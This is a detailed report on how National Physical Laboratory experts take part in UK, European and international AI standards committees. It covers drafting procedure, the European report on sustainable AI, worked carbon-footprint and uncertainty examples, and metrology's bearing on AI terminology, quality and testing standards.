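# The UK National Physical Laboratory in international AI standards committees

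## How UK experts reach the international AI standards committee

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) is the United Kingdom's national measurement institute. Its experts help committees write international standards that define artificial intelligence (AI) terms and set out how organisations should build, test and manage AI systems. Countries vote on these standards, and the UK votes through the British Standards Institution (BSI), its government-appointed national standards body. NPL itself has no vote, so an NPL scientist who wants to change a sentence in an AI standard has to persuade the other members of BSI's AI committee, then experts from other countries, and finally enough of the voting national bodies.

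Most of this happens out of public view. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes a list of the AI committee's projects but keeps the working documents behind a login. Outsiders can learn how experts reach the committee and read the finished standards, but they can rarely tell who proposed which words.

### What a measurement institute does

Metrology is the science of measurement, and a national metrology institute (NMI) is the body that maintains a country's measurement standards. A measurement standard is a reference, such as an object whose mass is known very precisely. Elsewhere in this report, "standard" means a document, such as those ISO publishes. NPL works on both kinds, which often causes confusion about its role.

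Each country has only one national metrology institute (NMI), according to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) position paper *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*. NPL has been the UK's NMI since 1900, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology is the NMI of the United States. An NMI keeps the national measurement references and makes other people's measurements traceable, with a stated uncertainty, to the International System of Units (SI), which includes the kilogram and the metre.

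Suppose a shop's scale reads 1,000 g for a bag of rice. The shopkeeper trusts the reading because a technician checked the scale against a reference weight. A calibration laboratory had compared that weight with a more accurate one, and further comparisons lead back to the national standard of mass and so to the SI kilogram. Traceability is this unbroken, documented chain of comparisons, with the uncertainty stated at each step. If one certificate is missing, the scale may still be right, but nobody can show that it is.

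Measurement uncertainty is a stated range or spread of values that could reasonably be attributed to the thing measured. Suppose, for illustration, that the reference weight contributes an uncertainty of 0.3 g and the scale's readings scatter by 0.4 g. If the two effects are independent, metrologists add the squares and take the square root, which gives √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 g. A bag that reads 1,000 g should therefore be reported as 1,000 g with an uncertainty of 0.5 g, and a second bag that reads 1,000.2 g may not be heavier.

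NPL argues in the same paper that AI needs this discipline too, and that an AI system's predictions should come with a reliable, quantitative statement of uncertainty. It also concedes that while the physical measurement system has been in place for more than a century, the equivalent for digital systems largely does not exist yet. The case for applying metrology to AI is NPL's own, and no standards committee has to accept it.

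### SC 42, JTC 21 and ART/1

The committee that writes international AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). It is a subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint information technology committee of ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO and IEC created SC 42 in 2017, and it first met in April 2018. The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat, and an American, Wael Diab, is due to chair it until the end of 2027. *Formal AI Standardization* (Jones and Tan, 2023), a set of BSI slides, lists 37 participating member countries and 22 observing ones in 2023. Participating countries vote on proposals for new work, while observers receive them for information.

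Working groups write the drafts. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) listed five of them in November 2024, with convenors from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China, and five more that SC 42 shared with other committees. The UK supplied both convenors of the joint group with the software engineering subcommittee. It has also supplied editors, who are responsible for the text of a draft. When SC 42 reappointed editors for 11 projects in October 2020, four of the projects had UK editors. Such posts give their holders knowledge of the text and some control over its wording, but the current procedures require project leaders and editors to set aside any national position.

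SC 42's European counterpart is CEN-CENELEC JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC are the European standards bodies for general and electrical subjects, and UK experts still take part in their work although the UK has left the EU. JTC 21 adopts international AI standards where they suit European needs and writes its own to support the EU's AI Act. The two committees also cooperate under the Vienna Agreement, which allows them to develop standards jointly. In 2022, SC 42 set up a group to consider which JTC 21 projects might be suitable for joint development.

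BSI has one national committee, ART/1, that mirrors both SC 42 and JTC 21 and also produces a separate UK portfolio, according to BSI's *ART/1* page. A mirror committee follows an international one and decides its country's comments and votes. The UK's comments and votes in SC 42 have to go through its national body, because the ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026) give each country one vote and one delegation in a joint committee and put a single national body in charge of circulating documents, commenting and voting.

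SC 42 lets 26 international organisations take part directly as what ISO calls category A liaisons. They include the OECD, the European Commission and the engineers' institute IEEE. These liaisons can comment and propose new projects, but they cannot vote. None of them is a metrology organisation, so the national committee matters more for a laboratory like NPL.

Jones and Tan counted 118 experts on ART/1 in 2023. Academic and research institutions accounted for 24%, large companies for 18%, individual experts for 16%, small and medium-sized firms for 14% and government for 6%, with consultancies, charities, trade associations and others making up the rest. Many of the experts an NPL member works with on the committee will have to meet the standard's requirements.

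ART/1 has a heavy workload for its size. In June 2026 BSI listed 110 of its documents as in progress, 45 as published and 12 as withdrawn. Slightly fewer than 110 were active, because the total includes proposals from December 2022 and April 2023 that were still at the first stage. If membership has stayed near its 2023 level, there is roughly one expert for each document in progress. Experts are not spread evenly across the documents, so a handful of people may well decide the UK position on a narrow technical point.

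The withdrawals on BSI's list are probably routine replacements. BSI withdrew BS ISO/IEC 42001:2023, the British edition of the best-known AI management standard, on 25 March 2026, and gave no reason on the page. The most likely explanation is that a European edition replaced it. BSI adopts every European standard as a British one, which would make the older British edition redundant, and Jones and Tan's 2023 schedule already included a European edition of 42001. The dates of two other withdrawals fit this explanation. The same schedule listed European editions of technical reports on bias and on neural-network robustness for 7 March 2024, and BSI withdrew the British editions on 29 February. The report on AI use cases seems to be a different case. SC 42 had decided to revise it, so a newer edition probably replaced it.

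### From proposal to publication

New procedural rules came into force on 5 October 2026. Until then JTC 1 and its subcommittees worked under a supplement of their own, which, as ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) announced, gave way to a single set of Directives for all ISO and IEC committees. A full International Standard passes through these stages:

| Stage | Document | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Preliminary work item | The committee explores an idea, which lapses after 24 months if no proposal follows |
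| Proposal | New work item proposal | Countries vote on whether to start |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Experts in a working group write the text |
| Committee | Committee draft | Countries comment and the experts work through the comments |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | Countries vote and comment again |
| Approval | Final draft | Countries vote on the finished text |
| Publication | International Standard | ISO and IEC publish |

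The new rules push committees to move faster. In *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, a circular to ISO's members, Rossi (2026) explained that every project must now belong to a working group, that committees may cut the ballot on a new proposal from 12 weeks to eight, and that a project must reach the approval stage within 36 months or be cancelled automatically. An International Standard can get one extension of up to a year. SC 42 has not always worked at that pace. It agreed in April 2022 to ballot a project on verification and validation analysis of AI systems, and in June 2026 ART/1 still listed a document of that title as awaiting publication.

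Under the Directives, time that a project spends on interlaboratory testing, in which several laboratories measure the same thing and compare results, does not count towards the limit. This exception could matter to a measurement institute, since it lets a committee gather evidence that a test method gives the same result in different laboratories without using up the project's allotted time.

Committees work by consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Committees must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. A note to the definition adds that "Consensus need not imply unanimity." A lone objector cannot stop a text simply by refusing to agree, but the committee has to deal with a serious objection before it moves on. SC 42 usually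 does reach unanimity at its plenaries. *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024) records votes as unanimous unless marked otherwise. However, those resolutions are mostly about running the programme, and the working groups handle disputes about wording.

Drafts need to pass a ballot as well as reach consensus. Early in 2026, ISO said an enquiry draft needed approval from at least 75% of the national members casting a vote, and a final draft needed the same. That was before the new Directives, but Rossi's list of the 20 main changes doesn't include a change to this threshold, so it probably still applies.

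SC 42 publishes technical specifications (TS) and technical reports (TR) as well as International Standards. An International Standard can set requirements, which an organisation must meet if it claims to follow the standard. A technical specification can also set requirements, but it has not become a full standard, often because the subject is still developing. A technical report informs and sets no requirements. In BSI's catalogue, full standards carry the prefix BS, while specifications and reports carry PD, for "published document". Reports are easier to start. The Directives call for a formal proposal ballot for a new standard or specification, whereas SC 42 approved two new technical reports by resolution at its April 2023 meeting, one of them on benchmarking the quality of AI systems.

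### An invented comment

The following example is invented but uses real rules. SC 42 circulates a committee draft of an International Standard on reporting the results of AI tests. One clause reads, "The report shall state the accuracy of the system." An NPL expert wants to add "and its measurement uncertainty".

The expert's reason is that an accuracy figure is less certain when it comes from a smaller test. A system that classifies 920 of 1,000 test images correctly has an accuracy of 92%. If the images are a random sample of those the system will meet, the 95% confidence interval is about 90.3% to 93.7%. If the system instead gets 92 of 100 right, its accuracy is still 92%, but the interval widens to roughly 87% to 97%. A buyer comparing the system with a rival at 94% should know which test produced the 92%.

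ART/1 is the first place where the comment can change. A member from a small company may worry about cost. Someone else will ask which uncertainty the expert means, since the calculation above covers only random variation in which images were chosen, not errors in the labels treated as correct answers. ART/1 might narrow the request to sampling uncertainty, or replace "shall", which marks a requirement in ISO documents, with "should", which marks a recommendation. The Directives expect a national body to settle its position at home, taking all interests into account, so ART/1 might also drop the comment, in which case an outsider would probably never learn that it had existed.

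If NPL's request survives, BSI sends it to SC 42 as a UK comment rather than an NPL one. The Directives ask countries to make their technical position clear early. They describe substantial comments first raised at meetings as counter-productive, because other delegations have no chance to consult at home. A request made at the committee draft stage is in good time, but by the final draft it would be too late to have much effect.

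The working group then goes through the comments from every country. It can accept the UK's words, rewrite them or reject them. It can also move the idea into a note or an informative annex, where it would not be binding, or leave it for a separate technical report. The outcome depends heavily on who attends. *ISO IEC SC42* (Sankaran, 2024), a report on the April 2024 meetings in Seoul, gives an example. Sankaran had submitted text on evaluating explanations for image classification to the verification and validation project, and used the meeting to ask Adam Leon Smith, the joint group's UK convenor, what refinements the text needed. Our imaginary NPL expert could do the same if BSI had nominated them to the working group. If nobody from the UK attends, the group has only the comment's written justification to go on.

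In the final ballot, the UK votes on the whole document. If the working group has turned the requirement into a note, ART/1 must decide whether that loss justifies voting against a standard it may otherwise want. A "no" from the UK alone would have little effect. If 37 countries voted, ten would have to vote against the standard to bring approval below 75%. ART/1 could also abstain, which the Directives recommend when a country lacks a national consensus or enough expert input.

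From May 2027 each published standard will carry a stability date, by which the committee must decide whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw it. A revision would reopen the text, and the NPL expert could resubmit a rejected comment, starting again with ART/1.

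## Which NPL experts take part and what they have produced

Valerie Livina is the NPL scientist with the clearest public link to the AI committees. The AI Standards Hub's *Valerie Livina* page describes her as a participant in AI standardisation committees at BSI, CEN and ISO. NPL founded the Hub with BSI and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, so the Hub is well placed to know. The page gives no committee numbers but almost certainly refers to ART/1, JTC 21 and SC 42. It does not specify whether Livina drafts text, comments on other people's drafts or mostly follows the work.

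Livina is a mathematician. According to NPL's *Valerie Livina* page, she joined the laboratory in 2012, became a principal scientist in 2020, and has spent years developing "tipping point analysis", a way of detecting early signs that a system such as the climate is about to change abruptly. Her AI work and the standards work traceable to her are both on energy and the environment. NPL's page about her doesn't mention standards committees, so the lack of any mention in a colleague's biography is weak evidence that the colleague doesn't sit on one.

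### Other NPL staff

Several of Livina's colleagues work on AI standards in a broader sense. Most details below come from speaker biographies on NPL's page for a November 2026 event, *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*. Those about Sundeep Bhandari come from the AI Standards Hub and from the *Sundeep Bhandari* page of RAi UK, a UK research programme on responsible AI.

| Person | Post at NPL | Standards work on record |
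|---|---|---|
| Valerie Livina | Principal scientist | Takes part in AI committees at BSI, CEN and ISO |
| Paul Duncan | Principal scientist, leads the Informatics group | Technical lead for NPL's part in the AI Standards Hub since 2022; co-chairs an international metrology task group on data quality |
| Stacie Hoffmann | Head of the Data Science and AI department | Previously the government's head of digital standards, overseeing the Hub |
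| Ana Alania | AI programme manager | Work includes developing international standards |
| Sundeep Bhandari | Chief digital innovation officer | Has led NPL's involvement in the Hub; sits on government groups that cover digital standards |

Only Livina's entry includes a formal AI standards committee. Duncan's task group belongs to the BIPM, the bureau that coordinates metrology between countries, and aims to standardise how metrologists handle data quality. Its conclusions could reach SC 42, but the group takes no part in drafting there, and neither the group nor the Hub has a vote.

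NPL also states on an undated page, *Data provenance and standards*, that it serves "on an ISO Big Data Analytics working group", but it does not name the expert involved. The group is probably SC 42's working group 2, which dealt only with big data until SC 42 widened its remit in April 2020. If so, the page may well describe the group's early years, and it does not show that NPL still has a member there.

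No one from NPL seems to hold office in SC 42. The two UK names on the November 2024 officer list from ISO/IEC JTC 1 are Adam Leon Smith and Stuart Reid, who convened the joint group on testing. A month earlier, SC 42 had reappointed editors for 27 projects. Smith edited two of the four projects with UK editors, and Milan Patel and Asif Malik edited one each. The resolutions identify people by country, not employer, but none of these names appears in the staff profiles that NPL and the Hub publish. Both lists are two years old, and someone from NPL could have taken a post since.

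Smith is also deputy chair of ART/1, and NPL put him on the programme for its November launch. He runs his own company and chairs the AIQI Consortium, which promotes the use of standards, testing and certification for responsible AI. His committee work is not NPL's, but he has real influence over the drafts, and NPL staff can presumably get a hearing from him.

### What the closed papers would settle

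Attendance lists and the comments that individual experts send to ART/1 are closed to the public, as are SC 42's working documents. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which NPL staff attend or what became of their suggestions. BSI's public page for ART/1 lists projects and their stages, but not members, comments or votes.

Little can be inferred about NPL experts' views from the UK votes that become public. At the October 2024 plenary the UK objected to six of SC 42's resolutions and abstained on a seventh. Australia and the United States shared one of the objections, which was to balloting a proposed technical specification on assessing the reliability of AI systems. That is a measurement subject, so an NPL expert might have had strong views on it, but SC 42 recorded no reasons for the objection. The expert could have pressed for it because the proposed method was weak, argued against it because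 the subject needed a document, or missed the discussion. The project went ahead, and in June 2026 it was on BSI's list of work in progress.

### The European report on sustainable AI

NPL's best documented committee work is *Environmentally sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (CEN/CLC/TR 18145:2025), a technical report from CEN-CENELEC's JTC 21. The project began on 24 February 2023, according to the German standards body DIN, which lists it under the report's original title, *Green and Sustainable AI*.

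The proposal was for a framework for quantifying AI's environmental impact, an assessment of AI over its whole life cycle, and a survey of how AI can control and optimise energy systems. It also sorted emissions into four "scopes". Scope 1 covers emissions from fossil fuel that an organisation burns itself, and scope 2 covers those from generating the electricity it uses. The proposal used scope 3 for emissions over a technology's life cycle, such as those from making the hardware, and scope 4 for emissions that AI helps to avoid. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the usual standard for company emissions reporting, defines only the first three.

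JTC 21 was due to finish the report in August 2024. CEN approved it on 10 February 2025 and published it on 25 February, two years after work began. The published scope drops the proposal's promise to "establish a framework" and includes only a description of the main environmental issues and an inventory of impacts and techniques. As a technical report, it sets no requirements. JTC 21 meant it to help with writing later standards and to support companies' voluntary reporting.

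The report has 31 pages. After the definitions, some of which it takes from SC 42's terminology standard, it deals with:

- AI's environmental impacts and Europe's energy infrastructure (clause 4)
- energy use, and how software, hardware and the choice of location can reduce it (clause 5)
- water, hardware materials, land and soil pollution (clause 6)
- cases where AI saves energy or other resources (clause 7)
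- quantification (clause 8)

A measurement institute would be expected to have most to offer on Clause 8, which takes up about seven pages, including roughly three on estimating an AI carbon footprint and two on comparing efficiency. In its announcement of the UK edition, BSI (2025) said the contents included formulae for carbon footprints and metrics for comparing AI with more conventional technology. It also promised readers a way to "precisely measure" their footprint. The clause's title, "AI carbon footprint estimation", is more careful. Estimation differs from measurement because a company can estimate its energy use by multiplying a processor's rated power by its running time, without metering anything.

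It is unclear how much of the report NPL wrote. The foreword credits only the committee, and BSI's announcement doesn't mention NPL. In *New AI Action roadmap to address environmental sustainability challenges*, an NPL news item from 4 March 2025, Livina called it a report "that NPL led". But NPL wrote in its position paper only that it "contributed to" the report, which it gave as an example of its work in global standards bodies.

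The two descriptions are compatible, since a project's leader also contributes to it. Livina's account deserves some weight because she takes part in the committees and works on exactly this subject. The project leader was probably someone from NPL, quite possibly Livina herself. But the claim that NPL led the work comes from NPL itself, and no public CEN document confirms it. Even if NPL did lead, experts from other countries could change the text, so individual sentences in the report can't be credited to NPL.

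### The international report

TR 18145 states in its scope that it is "aligned with equivalent activities" in SC 42's working group 4, meaning the technical report ISO/IEC TR 20226. This is the closest documented connection between NPL's work and an SC 42 publication, but its significance is easy to overstate.

SC 42 approved the international project at its plenary of October and November 2022, a few months before the European one began. Harm Ellens of Australia edited the international report, and SC 42 reappointed him in October 2024. Countries began voting on the final draft of that report, TR 20226, on 25 February 2025, the day the European report came out, so JTC 21 had aligned its text with a draft. The European report cites the international one as "Green and Sustainable AI", apparently by mistake, since that was the European project's former title.

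The finished international document, ISO/IEC's *Environmental sustainability aspects of AI systems* (2025), is about twice as long as the European report and differs in substance. It covers the AI hardware supply chain from mines and smelters to abandoned devices, and has a section on estimation versus measurement. It deliberately excludes the ways AI might improve sustainability, while the European report gives them a whole clause. The European report also accounts for electricity that crosses borders through interconnectors, the high-voltage cables between national grids.

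No public evidence shows that NPL wrote any part of TR 20226. Livina may have commented on it, given her ISO committee work. She and Ellens had a chance to discuss their work, because both contributed to a roadmap published in February 2025.

### The roadmap on AI sustainability standards

The roadmap is the Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Standardization for AI Environmental Sustainability* (2025). France's environment ministry led the work, with experts from ISO, IEEE and the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, and published it during the Paris AI Action Summit. It was meant to stop the standards bodies from producing conflicting methods. Livina is one of 32 named contributors and the only one with a UK affiliation.

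The roadmap is not a standard and is not binding. Its contributors set out four tasks for the standards bodies: agree on common indicators, develop methods for assessing them, collect good practice for reducing impacts, and give organisations a way to manage the trade-offs. They wanted assessments to cover an AI system's whole life, including the manufacture and disposal of its hardware. They also considered it essential that carbon footprint calculations account for grid interconnections and national fuel mixes. The scope of TR 18145 also addresses interconnectors, so Livina may have brought the subject to the roadmap, but it could equally have come from Emilia Tantar, another contributor who worked in JTC 21.

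The Coalition for Sustainable AI published an update, *Standardization for AI Environmental Sustainability* (2026), a year later for the AI Impact Summit in India. It expands the objectives from four to seven, adding indirect effects, new indicators such as noise and harm to biodiversity, and public understanding of the subject. Under the new text, where AI shares a data centre with other work, assessors should document the assumptions and uncertainties behind the share of the impact they assign to AI. Metrologists would approve of this change, but the update lists Livina as a contributor to the 2025 version only, so the published record credits it to other people.

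The update also lists a European successor to TR 18145, prEN 18287, on guidelines and metrics for the environmental impact of AI systems. According to DIN, work on it began in September 2025 in JTC 21's working group 4. As a draft European Standard, it will carry more weight than a technical report, so it is the most obvious place where the measurement clauses of TR 18145 could have a lasting effect. NPL has not publicly said that it is involved.

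### Working out a carbon footprint

The illustration below uses the general method for calculating emissions from electricity, multiplying the energy used by the carbon intensity of the supply. It is not from TR 18145. All the inputs except the power rating are invented.

Suppose a company trains a model on 100 processors for 100 hours. Each processor draws 1.2 kW, which Livina gave in NPL's news item as the upper end for recent processors. Together they use 100 × 1.2 × 100 = 12,000 kWh. If generating each kilowatt-hour emits 0.2 kg of carbon dioxide (CO2), the run emits 2,400 kg, or 2.4 tonnes.

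That figure leaves out cooling. Data-centre operators use a ratio called power usage effectiveness, which is the energy entering the whole building divided by the energy reaching the computing equipment. The international standard for this ratio is ISO/IEC 30134-2. With a ratio of 1.3, the run needs 15,600 kWh.

Making the processors also caused emissions, and the company has to decide what share to assign to this run. The 2025 roadmap suggests dividing them by time used. Suppose that making each processor emitted 300 kg and that it will work for 30,000 hours. The run uses one three-hundredth of those hours, so the company would assign it 1 kg per processor.

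| What the company counts | Calculation | CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors' electricity | 12,000 kWh × 0.2 kg | 2.40 tonnes |
| With cooling and other overheads | 15,600 kWh × 0.2 kg | 3.12 tonnes |
| With a share of manufacture | 3,120 kg + 100 kg | 3.22 tonnes |

Manufacture looks trivial here only because the electricity is fairly dirty. On a grid that emits 0.02 kg per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would account for 312 kg and the hardware for almost a quarter of the total.

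Electricity imported through interconnectors can change the result more than manufacture does. According to BSI, 20% of UK electricity was imported directly from the EU in 2024. If the company's 0.2 kg covers only domestic power, and a fifth of its supply comes from a neighbour at 0.05 kg, the average falls to 0.17 kg. The second row of the table then drops from 3.12 tonnes to 2.65. Two companies running the same job in the same building could report figures 15% apart because only one counted imported electricity.

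The inputs are also uncertain. Suppose the company knows the power draw to within 10%, the cooling ratio to within 5% and the carbon intensity to within 15%, and that these errors are independent. Because the three quantities are multiplied, their percentage uncertainties combine in the same way as the errors of the shop's scale, giving √(10² + 5² + 15²), or about 19%. The 3.12 tonnes therefore has an uncertainty of roughly 0.6 tonnes, so a rival's claim of 2.9 tonnes would not show that its system was cleaner.

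Real footprints are harder to calculate than the one in this example. Coalition for Sustainable AI contributors pointed out that most AI runs in data centres that do other work on the same machines, so someone has to divide up the electricity before the calculation can start. They also noted that failed and abandoned training runs are difficult to assign to any one system. If the company in the example had discarded two equally long attempts before the one that worked, its model's footprint would be 3.22 tonnes without those attempts or 9.66 tonnes with them, however accurate its meters were.

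## What measurement science adds to AI terms, quality, testing and robustness

An AI system's accuracy score, like a carbon footprint, depends on what the testers counted and how much data they had. NPL has written a good deal about reporting such results properly, and SC 42 has published standards on the same subjects, but no public record connects NPL with the wording of any SC 42 document discussed below.

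### Terminology

SC 42's main vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs, such as forecasts or decisions, for objectives that people have defined.

The committee intended other standards to use these definitions, and they have spread quickly. TR 18145, the European report on sustainable AI, copies the ones for "AI system" and "machine learning". The definition of "artificial intelligence" reappears in ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025). JTC 21 adopted the entire vocabulary unchanged in June 2023, which obliged the standards bodies of 34 countries to do the same and to withdraw any conflicting national standards by December. The British edition is BSI's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023). A definition approved by SC 42 can therefore determine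 the wording of documents whose writers never debated it.

"Accuracy" can mean different things to an AI developer and a metrologist. ISO/IEC's technical specification *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (TS 4213, 2022) defines it as the number of correctly classified samples divided by the number of all classified samples. JCGM's *VIM3 2.13 measurement accuracy*, an entry in the International Vocabulary of Metrology, defines it as how closely a measured value agrees with the true value, and a note adds that it "is not a quantity" and has no numerical value. A thermometer that reads 20.3 °C in a bath at 20.0 °C has an error of 0.3 °C. A metrologist would call it more accurate than one that reads 20.5 °C in the same bath, but would not say it has "an accuracy of 0.3".

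"Precision" also has two meanings. In TS 4213 it is the share of samples classified as positive that are positive, while metrologists use it for how closely repeated measurements agree. ISO and IEC are members of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), so they endorse both sets of meanings. Both sets are correct, but someone buying a measuring instrument that contains AI could find both on one data sheet.

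Under TS 4213, an answer is correct if it matches the label the testers treat as correct, which AI developers call the ground truth. ISO/IEC added a note to 22989 that ground truth does not always match the real-world value. An AI that agrees with a radiologist's labels on 95% of scans has an accuracy of 95%, even if some of those labels are wrong. A metrologist would want to know how uncertain the labels were.

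Some NPL scientists would like to bring the two vocabularies together by changing the metrologists' vocabulary rather than SC 42's. In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology*, Adel, Bilson and colleagues (2024) proposed extending the VIM to machine learning by treating a trained model as a measurement model, the formula that turns inputs into a measured value. For example, a laboratory finds a density by dividing mass by volume. A neural network also turns inputs into a value, but it has learned its formula from data, and the formula generally has no straightforward physical meaning. The proposal may be well timed, since a draft of a new edition, SIST's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), came out in February 2026.

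NPL has also developed an AI terminology tool with the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. NPL says the tool helps people in different countries understand where international frameworks for AI governance agree and where they differ. Unlike 22989, it compares terms without setting their definitions.

The tool may have grown out of *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024), which the same department funded. The paper compares how the EU, the OECD, the American institute NIST and a UK government unit used the main terms for trustworthy AI. Such a comparison could help ART/1 spot a word that two countries use differently before it causes an argument in SC 42, but there is no evidence that the committee has used one.

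### Quality

SC 42's quality model for AI systems, ISO/IEC 25059, divides quality into characteristics that a buyer and a developer can discuss one by one. It builds on a general software model, ISO/IEC 25010, whose characteristics include reliability, security and usability, and adds some that matter for AI. For instance, functional adaptability is how well a system learns from new data, and intervenability is whether an operator can step in to prevent harm. Robustness comes under reliability. The model names these characteristics, but someone else has to decide how to measure them and what score is good enough.

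The ISO/IEC 5259 series does a similar job for data. Its parts cover terminology, measures of data quality, management requirements, processes and governance. The measures include familiar ones, such as completeness, and others aimed at machine learning, such as class balance and how well the data represent the population of interest. BSI published the British edition of a sixth part, on visualising data quality, in May 2026.

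In *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, NPL scientists Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) divided data testing into two questions: "is it the right data?" and "is the data right?" Their main example is a system that sorts brain scans into healthy, mildly impaired and Alzheimer's groups. Checking that the values in each scan fall within the correct range helps answer the second question. The first is harder to answer because people seldom have a brain scan without a reason, so the data may contain too few healthy brains.

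Metrology has more to add on traceability, another word with two meanings. In ISO/IEC 25012, the general data quality model that the 5259 series draws on, it means an audit trail of who accessed or changed the data. In metrology, it means a chain linking a measurement back to a measurement standard. If a factory trains an AI system on furnace temperatures, an audit trail can show that nobody altered the readings, but not that the sensor was measuring correctly.

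Thermocouples, a common type of temperature sensor, can degrade at high temperatures and start to give wrong readings. NPL has developed one containing a small metal ingot that melts at a known temperature. In a 2024 paper, Adel and colleagues described a machine learning model that finds when melting begins, with an uncertainty, so that users can recalibrate the device. Readings from such a sensor come with evidence of their accuracy that an audit trail cannot supply. The idea would be useful for the 5259 series, but no public document shows that NPL has proposed it there.

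The most direct comment by an NPL scientist on an SC 42 standard is Levene's article for the AI Standards Hub, *How ISO/IEC 42001 guides organisations toward Trustworthy AI*. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage its AI. Levene observed that the standard mentions machine learning only in its annexes, and thought organisations should be doing much of what it covers for all their computer systems anyway. The standard does not mention generalisability, the ability of a system to deal with data it has not seen before. Levene also asked whether existing software metrics are sufficient for systems that contain AI, and left the question open.

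These omissions are less damaging than they sound. 42001 is a management standard, and a management standard that prescribed technical tests would quickly become outdated. SC 42 had also partly answered the question about metrics when it wrote 25059, which it would have had little reason to do if the existing software model had been enough. But Levene is right about generalisability. A company could follow 42001 carefully and still deploy a system that works well only on data like its training data. Levene was commenting on a finished standard, and nothing suggests that SC 42 has responded.

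### Testing

TS 4213 is the closest thing SC 42 has to a laboratory test method. Testers choose the classification task and the metric, run the evaluation, collect the system's answers and calculate the results. They must test all the systems they compare on the same data, which must not have appeared in training, and developers must not use it to adjust a system's settings. ISO/IEC also gave examples of less obvious mistakes. If all the cat photographs are in high resolution and all the dog photographs are in low resolution, a system can learn to tell the animals apart by resolution.

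Accuracy alone can mislead. If 950 of 1,000 parts from a production line are sound, a system that labels every part sound is 95% accurate but misses all 50 defective parts. TS 4213 therefore includes other metrics, such as recall, the share of actual positives (here, the defective parts) that the system finds.

Even when accuracy is the right metric, a small gap between two systems may be due to chance. Suppose system A classifies 950 of 1,000 images correctly. If the images are a random sample, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or about 0.69 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 93.6% to 96.4%. System B gets 940 right, or 94%, on a separate sample of the same size. The gap is one percentage point, with a 95% interval from about −1 to +3, so B is not clearly worse.

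This comparison would break the rules of TS 4213 because the two systems were tested on different images. When both are tested on the same 1,000 images, testers can use the McNemar test, one of the significance tests in TS 4213. It uses only the images that one system got right and the other got wrong. The scores are the same in both rows below.

| How the errors fall | Both wrong | Only A wrong | Only B wrong | Chance of a split this uneven if the systems are equally good |
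|---|---|---|---|---|
| The systems often fail on different images | 30 | 20 | 30 | About 20% |
| The systems mostly fail on the same images | 48 | 2 | 12 | About 1% |

In the second row, the buyer has good reason to prefer A. A report that gave only the two accuracy scores would hide this.

The interval around A's score does not account for mistakes in the labels or for changes in the data after deployment. Suppose a factory replaces some of its cameras, so that a fifth of the images look different, and A gets only 80% of those right. Its overall accuracy falls to 92%, well below the bottom of the interval. Testing on another 10,000 of the old images would have narrowed the interval without revealing the problem.

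Levene and colleagues took the strict metrological view that "any measurement reported without an associated uncertainty is incomplete". NPL's scientists apply this to individual answers as well as to overall scores. In *Uncertainty quantification in trustworthy AI*, Levene and Wooldridge imagined a doctor who should give a positive diagnosis only if an AI system's estimate is above a threshold. If the threshold is 7.0 and the estimate is 7.3, the estimate alone points to a positive diagnosis. But if the system also gives a range of 6.8 to 7.8, which includes the threshold, the doctor should say that the result is uncertain and get a second opinion.

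Such statements help only if they are reliable. In their 2025 report, Adel and colleagues recommended calibration analysis, which compares the probabilities a system gives with how often it is right. If a system gives its answers an 80% probability of being correct in 500 cases but is right in only 350 of them, or 70%, it is overconfident. The analysis needs labelled data that the developers did not use for training.

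SC 42 is turning TS 4213 into a full International Standard with a wider scope. The ISO/IEC draft, *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), reached the enquiry stage on 29 May 2026, and ISO/IEC intend it to replace the 2022 specification. The addition of regression (predicting a number rather than a category) should interest NPL most, because regression is the typical use of machine learning in metrology, according to Adel and colleagues' 2024 paper.

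The *Overview of testing AI systems*, or TS 42119-2, is more general. It adapts an existing software testing series, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI, with testers choosing tests based on the system's risks. According to ISO/IEC, it came from SC 42's joint group with the software engineering subcommittee. Other parts of the series cover verification and validation, red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) and generative systems that answer text prompts with text. Those systems need a separate document because there is rarely a single correct answer to compare a chatbot's output with.

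Levene and colleagues had written about several of the same problems 19 months earlier. One of their methods, metamorphic testing, makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as rotating a photograph, and checks that the answer stays the same. They also discussed how testers can tell when they have tested enough. For ordinary software, a common measure is the share of the code that the tests run. The equivalent for a neural network is the share of its neurons that the tests activate, but Levene and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that this works well. They suggested marking down a test set that is too similar to the training data, too different from it, or unlike the conditions in which people will use the system. TS 42119-2 also has a section on specialist coverage measures, but both documents could easily have drawn on the same research.

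Two SC 42 projects go further into measurement. TR 42106 is an overview of "differentiated benchmarking" of AI quality characteristics, a phrase that suggests comparing systems one characteristic at a time rather than by a single overall score. BSI listed it at the approval stage in June 2026. TS 25570 is the reliability project that the UK did not want to put to a ballot in 2024. It was less advanced, and BSI gave 27 October 2026 as the start of drafting.

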